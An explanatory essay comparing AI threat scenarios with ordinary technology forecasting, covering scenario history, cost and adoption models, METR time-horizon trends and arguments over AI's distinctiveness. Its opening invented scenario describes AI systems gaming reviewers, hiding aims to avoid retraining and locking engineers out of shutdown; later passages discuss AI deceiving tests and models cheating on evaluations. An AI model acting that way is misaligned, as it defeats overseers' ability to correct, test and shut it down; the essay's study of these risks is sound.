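# AI threat scenarios: how futurists construct them, and how they differ from ordinary technology forecasts

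## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

AI threat scenarios are accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could kill, subjugate or sideline humanity. Philosophers, AI researchers, professional futurists and government foresight teams write them, some as a few paragraphs of argument and some as long stories with dates and characters. Most writers offer them as possibilities to reason about, in a tradition that goes back to American nuclear planning in the 1950s. An ordinary technology forecast instead states what is likely to happen and when.

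Two invented examples illustrate the difference. The first is a forecast: there is a 30 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2030, at least one of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will employ no human researchers. The second is a scenario in which a company hands its research to AI systems, which design better successors every few weeks until the newest ones outclass any human scientist. Their training rewarded work that looked good to reviewers, so they pursue high marks rather than the company's aims. They hide this to avoid being retrained. Governments and other firms rent them to run power grids and payment networks. When engineers eventually try to switch the systems off, the systems lock them out, and nobody regains control.

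That short story illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI. In the story, it leads to *superintelligence*, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, in this case high marks. In a *takeover*, AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, so the story can end in one even if nobody dies.

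On 1 January 2031 anyone will be able to check whether the event in the forecast happened. That won't show whether 30 per cent was the right number, since it allows for both outcomes. Only a long run of forecasts can test a forecaster's numbers, because about three in ten of all the events given a 30 per cent chance should happen. The scenario will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, because every added detail is one more thing that has to come true, but this is a weak objection to it. A stronger objection would be that one of its steps is implausible. Perhaps no company would let AI systems reach their own off switch, or perhaps training of that kind does not produce such aims. The scenario could also be useful without ever coming true, if a company read it and moved the switch out of their reach.

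### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that people can later check against events. A projection is what would happen if present trends continued undisturbed. If a firm runs 1,000 AI agents and has doubled the number every year, the projection for three years ahead is 8,000. That calculation remains correct even if the firm goes bankrupt next month. It becomes a forecast only when somebody asserts that the doubling will continue.

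A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, which need not be the most likely one. Futurists have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what the word means, but Spaniol and Rowland (2018) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions in *Defining scenario* and found a good deal of agreement. Scenarios concern the future and the outside forces at work in it, take the form of a story, are possible and plausible, and come in sets whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another. The sample came mainly from one school of business planning, which may explain some of the agreement. In AI, the word is commonly used without requiring a set. The British government's AI scenarios do form a set, but AI 2027, probably the best-known AI story of recent years, is one detailed narrative with two endings.

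Calling a future plausible means judging that it is internally consistent and conflicts with nothing known, without estimating its probability. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that generates scenarios, so it defines such criteria precisely enough for a computer to apply. It counts a scenario as plausible if it can happen, whether or not it is likely, and treats all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. It tests for internal consistency separately. In its simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, a cartel of oil producers can impose an embargo, and the cartel can also split. The program rejects any scenario in which the embargo stays in force after the split, because a divided cartel could not enforce it. A scenario should also be relevant to the decision at hand and challenge what the organisation already expects.

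The same program illustrates what it would mean for a set of scenarios to be right. It produced eight narratives of at most five events each, starting from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. In these narratives, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three wars had broken out among these countries by January 2026, and each matches the ending of one of the scenarios. A forecaster who had predicted all five wars would have been wrong about two, but a planner who had prepared for all five would have been ready for every war that occurred. The program was built after the events, so this result is weaker evidence than a set of scenarios published in 2021 would have been.

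Scenarios also differ in direction. Exploratory scenarios start from the present and trace what could follow, while normative scenarios start from a desired future and work back to the steps that would lead there (backcasting). The French foresight association Futuribles places the contrast in the methodological debates of the 1960s and 1970s, when the American strategist Herman Kahn favoured scenarios that follow trends and Hasan Özbekhan developed ones that start in the future and end in the present. Most AI threat scenarios are exploratory, at least in form. A writer who first settles on human extinction and then looks for a path to it also works backwards, but from an outcome to be avoided.

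### What Kahn, Wack and Berger wanted

Kahn worked on nuclear war at RAND, a research organisation that began as a US Air Force project. The European Environment Agency dates the formal use of scenarios to RAND in the late 1950s, when researchers described states of the world in which rival weapons systems or strategies would have to perform. The word "scenario" came from film. As Spaniol and Rowland retell it, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the term, which Hollywood had replaced with "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making a story rather than forecasting.

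No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so Kahn had no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, proposed scenarios as "artificial 'case histories'" that would partly make up for the shortage of real ones. Writing them also forced analysts to work out details they could avoid when thinking abstractly, such as who moves first, how the other side interprets the move, and where a different choice would change the course of events. Kahn warned against considering only the most probable course of events, arguing that history regularly produces sequences that observers would have found implausible beforehand.

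Critics objected that such plots came from paranoid minds, and that stories cut off from reality could mislead. Kahn answered the first charge by saying that planners have a duty to think about how things go wrong. He answered the second by saying that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", that nobody can be sure what is cut off from a future reality, and that even an unrealistic scenario can help a discussion by showing that some possibility is unrealistic. But if realistic and unrealistic scenarios are both useful, it is hard to say what would count as a failure of the method, and Kahn allowed criticism only of particular scenarios.

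Pierre Wack, an economist, had a different complaint about forecasts. He headed the business environment division of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell's planning group from 1971 to 1981, and the oil industry had plenty of past data. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, grants that forecasts are often reasonably accurate but thinks this makes them dangerous. They usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so companies come to trust them in quiet years, and they fail at the major shifts, when companies need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

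Wack had met Kahn's methods while working for Shell in France. His team's first scenarios merely combined obvious unknowns, such as a large or a small supply of natural gas, and managers could do nothing with them. So the planners turned to the interests of each oil-producing country. They concluded that no country had both ample reserves and the ability to spend the income from pumping them freely, which meant that the producers with the most oil had good reason to hold it back. In September 1972 they showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In one, a disruption of oil supply arrived in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The other family kept business as usual alive, and one of its members needed what the planners called three miracles:

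- very large finds in all the oil provinces at once;
- producing countries content to drain their reserves for money they could not use;
- no war, accident or surge in demand to strain a system without spare capacity.

Managers who expected steady expansion could now see the assumptions behind that expectation. The embargo came in autumn 1973, well before the date in the scenarios.

By Wack's own count, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had really acted on the 1972 scenarios. Shocked by this, he decided that the planners' aim should be to change the picture of the world on which managers based their decisions. A good document was not enough to do that, and a more accurate forecast would not have done it either.

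Shell's scenario work, often described as a victory over prediction, included a good forecast. By 1973 Wack's group regarded the disruption as predetermined, in the way that heavy rain on the upper Ganges means high water downstream some days later. Only the timing, the size of the price rise and people's reactions remained uncertain. In *Ghost in a Shell*, the historian Andersson (2020) writes of "considerable hyperbole" in the management literature that followed Wack's articles. She argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence governments and the public, defending the standing of oil companies while the producing states challenged it. Wack confirms at least that Shell briefed the governments of the main oil-consuming countries on the coming disruption.

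In France, the philosopher Gaston Berger had meanwhile revived the old word *prospective* in a 1957 article. Goeminne and Mutombo's *The field of scenarios* traces the French school to the alleged shortcomings of forecasts from quantitative models. Berger described *prospective* as an attitude before it was a method or a discipline, according to the World Futures Studies Federation's *Pourquoi faire de la prospective* (2020). It meant looking far ahead, looking widely by bringing together people with different skills and responsibilities, and analysing in depth. It also meant taking risks and thinking of human beings, as the Walloon foresight institute IWEPS explains in *Qu’entend-on par « attitude prospective » ?*. Berger illustrated the need to look far ahead with a car travelling fast at night, which needs headlights that reach further. Even an accurate prediction could not settle which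 future a country should choose, and in 1959 Berger wrote that turning to the future means passing from "seeing" to "doing".

The French tradition of *prospective* gives preferred futures a central place, whereas *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) describes scenarios as "not projections, predictions, or preferences".

### The futures cone

Futurists often sort these kinds of future with a diagram called the futures cone. The cone starts at the present and widens with time, because more can happen in thirty years than in one. Norman Henchey distinguished four classes of future in 1978, Charles Taylor drew a "cone of plausibility" in 1990, and Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold put the four classes into a cone in 1994. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) recounts this history and defines each class by a verb.

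| Class of future | Verb | What the judgement rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | might happen | knowledge that nobody has yet but that someone might gain |
| Plausible | could happen | present understanding of physical laws and social processes |
| Probable | is likely to happen | present trends, often in numbers |
| Preferable | should happen | values |

In Voros's cone of futures, the probable futures lie inside the plausible ones, which lie inside the possible ones. Voros puts the projected future, a single line that continues the past, at the centre. The "preposterous" futures, which people dismiss as ridiculous or impossible, lie outside the possible ones. Preferable futures can fall anywhere in the cone, since people may want what is coming anyway or something outlandish.

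All these classes are judgements people make in the present, and these judgements change over time. People once considered the Moon landing preposterous, later projected it, and then saw it happen. Some people consider an AI takeover preposterous and others consider it probable, and the cone only lets them say where they disagree.

The distinction between plausible and probable has caused the most trouble, and schools of scenario planning are divided over it. Those who keep the two apart argue from deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or even the list of possible outcomes. Probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent over a complete list of outcomes, and nobody can write that list for thirty years ahead. To judge whether a story is plausible, a planner only has to decide whether it is coherent, without knowing all the others, and so, they argue,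 can consider more extreme futures than a forecaster would.

People seem to judge plausibility from the same experience they use to judge probability. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, review earlier work in which people called a scenario plausible when it matched past events. They then ran an experiment with 264 graduates who were not experts in scenario planning. Each participant studied diagrams of the forces behind British house prices and deaths from COVID-19 in England, then gave a high and a low value for each on a date some months ahead. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" ones and a third "surprising" ones.

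For house prices, the gap between the high and low values averaged roughly £76,000 in the "probable" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £193,000 in the "surprising" group. The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was small (0.27 standard deviations) and statistically significant only on a one-sided test. For COVID-19 deaths, the "probable" and "plausible" groups did not differ significantly, and the "surprising" group again gave the widest range. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that planners who want people to consider extremes should ask for surprises. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, had already argued against treating plausibility and probability as an either/or choice, and for a wider range of combinations.

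The participants worked alone for about twenty minutes and produced numbers rather than stories, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a group of experts can do in a long workshop. It applies more directly to ordinary readers, who may take "plausible" to mean "probable" when an author means only that nothing known rules out an AI takeover.

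## How is ordinary technological change forecast, and how well?

An engineer forecasting what solar panels will cost in ten years usually starts with what they have cost over the past thirty and extends the trend, a method called trend extrapolation. Forecasters also use the typical pattern by which new products spread, and they ask experts when they have no numbers.

### Trends in cost

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number ever built doubles. Wright's law is

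cost = a·x^(−b)

where x is cumulative output (all the units made so far), a is the cost of the first unit and b determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, that factor is 0.8, a fall of 20 per cent. Three doublings leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, of the original cost. If the 1,000th unit cost $100, the 8,000th should cost about $51. The next three doublings bring the cost down to about $26, but the firm has to make another 56,000 units to get there.

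Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. A graph of cost against cumulative output is called an experience curve. Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). Its main rival is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of output. (The original Moore's law was that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.) Under Wright's law, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them, but under Moore's law its purchases don't affect the cost. The two laws give almost the same forecasts when output grows exponentially. If cumulative output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, then the cost falls by 20 per cent every two years,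 as it would under Moore's law.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar power, with 10 to 39 years of annual data for each. They fitted the rules to the data before a given past year and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened later, a procedure known as hindcasting. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by Moore's law. The two did about equally well because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A rule that combined them fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the statistical comparison.

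Forecast errors grew with time in a fairly regular way, so a forecaster can estimate how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

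Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived such margins mathematically. They treated cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it falls at an average rate but is also changed by random shocks every year. After rescaling, the errors for 53 technologies fitted a single distribution. Using Wright's law alongside Moore's offers little protection against these shocks, because the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts in the tests in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

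These results apply to technologies that were already established. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, so their sample excluded inventions that never reached the market, and output rarely fell much for the technologies it included. Forecasts for established technologies can also be biased. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgement with Moore's and Wright's laws on six energy technologies, in which every method tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

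### How new products spread

Adoption usually follows an S-curve: a few people buy a new product at first, then many do in a short time, and finally sales to new customers slow down because most potential buyers already own one. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the standard model of this process in 1969. Let F(t) be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. The hazard rate, meaning the rate at which those who have not yet adopted do so, is

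p + qF(t)

Here p stands for influences from outside, such as advertising, and q for the influence of people who already own the product.

Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.4 per year. At the start, about 3 per cent of the market adopts per year. Once half the market has adopted, the hazard rate for the other half is 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 23 per cent, so new adopters amount to 11.5 per cent of the whole market per year. At 90 per cent adoption the hazard rate is 39 per cent, but only a tenth of the market remains, so new adopters fall to just under 4 per cent of the whole market per year.

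The forecaster also has to estimate how many people will eventually adopt. Early sales are little help, because the lower part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. The model works best when the forecaster can take values for p, q and the size of the market from similar products whose adoption is already complete.

### Asking experts

When experts discuss a question in a meeting, the most senior or talkative can sway the rest. Researchers at RAND, where Kahn worked, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to prevent this. A coordinator questions each expert separately, asking for example when half of new lorries will drive themselves. The coordinator then sends everyone the median answer and the range of the middle half, and asks those outside that range for their reasons. The experts read these reasons, which are anonymous, and answer again. The rounds continue until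 the answers stop changing much.

If experts' answers range from 2030 to 2070 in the first round and from 2038 to 2048 in the last, they agree more, but they could all still be wrong. Some may have changed their answers because they learned something, and others because they disliked disagreeing with the group.

Few people go back to check long-range expert forecasts. Kahn had defended scenarios as something other than prediction, but in 1967 he and Anthony Wiener also published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002, and more than 40 per cent of the predictions counted as successes, Funk (2017) reports in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. The share was about 80 per cent in computing and communications, where costs had fallen steadily for decades. The overall success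 rate is poor for innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called very likely.

Funk examined a more recent set, the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that the editors of MIT's *Technology Review* chose in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005 after consulting experts. Funk judged each technology by the size of its market, mostly in 2015. Seven of the choices, such as "enviromatics", were too vague to check. Of the other 33, four had annual sales above $10 billion and 21 had sales below $1 billion. The editors had missed eight technologies that passed $10 billion, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion). Funk identified these omissions with hindsight, which is much easier than choosing winners in advance. Funk blames the poor results partly on the editors' focus on university science rather than on how new products reach the market.

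### The same methods applied to AI

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. It introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to carry out software tasks and records how long they take, then has each AI system attempt the same tasks several times. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

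chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs and k determines how sharply success drops off. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is called the 50 per cent time horizon. A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the system can work alone, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

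In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data, lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. One year of further growth would bring the horizon to about 18 hours at the slower rate and 34 hours at the faster one.

METR measured several more models over the following months and published an updated trend in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the faster trend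 had forecast this fairly well and the slower one had predicted less than half the actual figure, but a forecaster in 2025 would have had to guess which to use.

The horizons themselves are much less certain than their growth. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 61 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks METR was then using took people 16 hours or more, so it had little evidence about the strongest systems. METR (2026) found that cheating also made the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure. According to Metavert, it was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR handles human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic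 error in completion times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A correct forecast of the horizon may still be a bad guide to what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the horizons from a general index of AI ability, without METR tests of those models. But METR also stresses that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that AI does worse on messy ones. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom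 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, so their forecasts can be checked directly against what happened. Epoch AI, a research group, helped analyse the answers. Five of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

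| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
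| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks, except for Cybench, but expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. The starting figure they received was partly out of date, since the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling that figure, at the high end of what many respondents assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion. The growth also makes one of *Technology Review*'s choices look better. Natural language processing, which the editors picked in 2001, was still a market of less than $5 billion in Funk's data, and these three companies now earn several times that, largely from language models.

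The survey attracted people who expected fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That half forecast 2025 about as accurately as the respondents who expected such machines later, so one year's results are weak evidence of who is right about the next ten.

### When these methods work

Extrapolation is best supported when there are many past cases. Nagy and colleagues could estimate the likely error of a solar power forecast because they had 61 other technologies to compare it with. METR has one trend, for one kind of technology, and its confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about the data rather than how often such trends stop holding.

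The quantity also has to keep the same meaning as it grows. Dollars per kilowatt-hour more or less do, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like a thermometer's. For example, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found in METR's data that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take thirty. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading benchmarks also often stop registering progress within two years of release because scores reach the ceiling, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

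Extrapolation also assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue to drive it. METR fits an exponential curve partly because it has seen no slowdown. It rejects an S-curve because, with data from only the early part of the curve, tiny differences would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but there may still be one. Trends can also speed up, as METR's did after 2023.

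Finally, forecasters need to find out when they are wrong. Meteorologists, whose confidence matches their results well according to research that Funk cites, learn the next day whether it rained. AI forecasters sometimes find out within months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a single new model had made that look much too low, and Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours. METR's November estimate of a work week, made with a different set of tasks, is close to the top of the January range and well below the March guess, so the correction may have gone too far. By contrast, Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks resolved forecasts of when AI will be able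 to do most economically valuable work as well as people, so no one can use past results to judge how far to trust the forecasts that are still open.

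## Why might threats from AI need different methods?

Trend extrapolation works best when there are many past cases and results arrive soon enough for forecasters to correct themselves. People who think AI threats need special methods say an AI takeover would provide neither. They point to five differences from ordinary technological change: nothing similar has happened before, the technology may act on its own aims, it may speed up its own development, nobody could undo the outcome, and an extinction would leave nobody to record it. Older technologies share some of these features.

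| Claimed difference | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Electrification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No similar past cases | Mostly shared: one war, in which only one side had the bomb | Partly shared: natural epidemics are a rough guide | Not shared: steam power came before |
| Aims of its own | Not shared: people decide | Not shared, though pathogens evolve | Not shared |
| Speeds up its own development | Not shared | Not shared | Weakly shared |
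| Nobody can undo it | Shared for an all-out war | Shared for a worldwide release | Not shared |
| No survivors to record it | Shared only if everyone dies | Shared only if everyone dies | Not shared |

### No similar past cases

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society should treat AI like earlier powerful technologies, but they accept that AI catastrophe has no useful reference class, meaning a set of similar past events. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that a sound probability can come from past cases, as when a car insurer counts accidents, or from an exact model, as when a poker player calculates the odds. Neither method works for AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

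Estimates of nuclear war have a similar weakness. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, cites these figures in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) and concludes that the risk from AI is harder to estimate, but only by degree.

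There may still be a difference in kind. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs. Nobody can write a complete list of the harms AI could do. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, explain the difficulty with a simple insurance model:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of catastrophes in a period and each Z is the loss from one of them. Even an insurer who knew N would need some idea of what could go wrong before estimating each Z.

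Insurers already estimate losses from some events that have never happened. The American government's terrorism insurance programme asked them to do so for a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the size of the bomb and the wind. Insurers could work on the figures once someone had described the event. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count the harms of drugs. The lack of a reference class is therefore a good reason to write scenarios, as it was for Kahn, but it isn't unique to AI and may become less severe.

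### Aims of its own

Unlike a warhead or a power station, a misaligned AI system would have aims, and it might anticipate what its developers will do. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, but they can't work out which drug doctors will try next. If an AI system could anticipate its developers, tests would be less informative. A bridge that holds up under heavy lorries in a test will probably hold up afterwards, but an AI system that recognises a test could behave well only until the test is over.

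Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary engineering to deal with most such problems. If a robot were told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. To guard against deception, developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to look for lies, and limit what any system can reach. Alexander replies that such defences assume a weak opponent. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service, and intelligence services work hard to make sure their own agents are loyal.

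Nuclear planners also faced opponents who hid their intentions and adapted. Past behaviour is a poor guide to an opponent with a reason to change it, so war games and scenarios suit such threats better than estimates based on past frequencies, but these methods are decades old. AI developers have one advantage over Kahn, since they can inspect and retrain the possible opponent. This helps little if the system can deceive them or if they don't understand what they find inside it.

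### Speeding up its own development

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Electrification had a weak version of this feedback, because electric tools helped factories make more electrical equipment, but people still designed it. Pathogens multiply quickly, but they do no research.

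How much faster research becomes depends largely on the steps that AI doesn't speed up. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on whether AI has begun to improve itself, applies a rule from computing called Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes half the work ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 2. If AI could speed up 90 per cent of the work, the limit would be 10, and at 99 per cent it would be 100. A small speed-up today is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI did nearly everything. But p may never get that high, because large training runs take months and data centres take years to build.

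The evidence from Google DeepMind in 2026 is mixed. By September, AI was making 91.3 per cent of the company's code changes, according to Huxiu, but only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of AI capability rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

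On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

The two statements are compatible. Sarma and colleagues note that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace. If research is getting harder, AI could be a major factor in the gains without speeding them up. More frequent releases, which Kavukcuoglu also credited to AI, don't necessarily mean faster improvement either. The October finding is the better evidence on speed because it rests on a measured index, though it covers one company and an earlier period. In its November assessment, METR did find an acceleration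 at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

Self-acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own development, is the difference that would most undermine ordinary forecasting. If AI took over nearly all AI research, trends from years of mostly human research would no longer be a reliable guide, and the change could begin inside a company before outsiders saw any sign of it.

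### No second attempt

Electricity became safer because people survived the early fires and electrocutions and changed the wiring rules. Narayanan and Kapoor give other examples, including American steamboats, meatpacking and the sudden stock market crash of 2010, after which regulators required mechanisms that halt trading. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe in this way. AI shares this difficulty with older threats, such as an all-out nuclear war or a pathogen that killed nearly everyone.

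All these technologies can fail on a small scale first. Small failures are useful warnings of a large one if they resemble it, as a fire in one house resembles a fire in a whole street. A misaligned system that cooperated until it was powerful enough to win would give much less warning.

Research could also settle some questions before anything goes wrong. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of risk "speculative" and include catastrophic misalignment in it, because the true risk may be zero and research may be able to show whether it is. They exclude nuclear war, because more observation is unlikely to reveal whether one will happen. Alexander rejects the distinction, since somebody who knew the whole future would put the chance of either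 kind of event at 0 or 100 per cent.

Alexander also compares people who set speculative risks aside to the "base-raters" whom the economist Tyler Cowen described on 3 March 2020. Base-raters doubted the worst forecasts for COVID-19 because the world usually doesn't change very quickly, while "growthers" extrapolated the spread of the virus. This is a single case chosen with hindsight, and Alexander acknowledges that other alarms, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on AI for now, but they don't propose to ignore the risk. They want governments to fund research on it and monitor failures.

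### No survivors to keep the record

If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50 per cent chance of extinction per century, about 125 would still be inhabited after three centuries, all with a record of no extinctions. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, about 997 would still be inhabited, with the same record. Philosophers call the resulting bias the anthropic shadow.

If the inhabitants may treat their survival like any other evidence, it favours the lower risk by about eight to one. Defenders of the anthropic shadow argue that it is only weak evidence, because the inhabitants could never have observed their own extinction.

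This is the weakest of the five reasons for giving AI its own methods. The bias affects long records of events that could have killed everyone, such as asteroid impacts, and there is no such record for AI. It applies to nuclear war and engineered pathogens only to the extent that they would leave no survivors, because smaller disasters remain in the record and forecasters can still learn from them.

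### The case for normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They distinguish four steps: inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and the wider changes in organisations and laws that follow. One step can advance faster than the next, and they think benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. That leaves people many chances to intervene, however quickly the methods improve.

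Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners did not gain much efficiency from electric power until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, changed how they organised work, and hired and trained people differently. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened, the benefits barely appeared in productivity statistics.

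Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, because much of what a firm knows is not in writing and researchers can't rush experiments on people. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. Test results can also mislead. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic seemed accurate in development but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

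Widespread use can also be shallow. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

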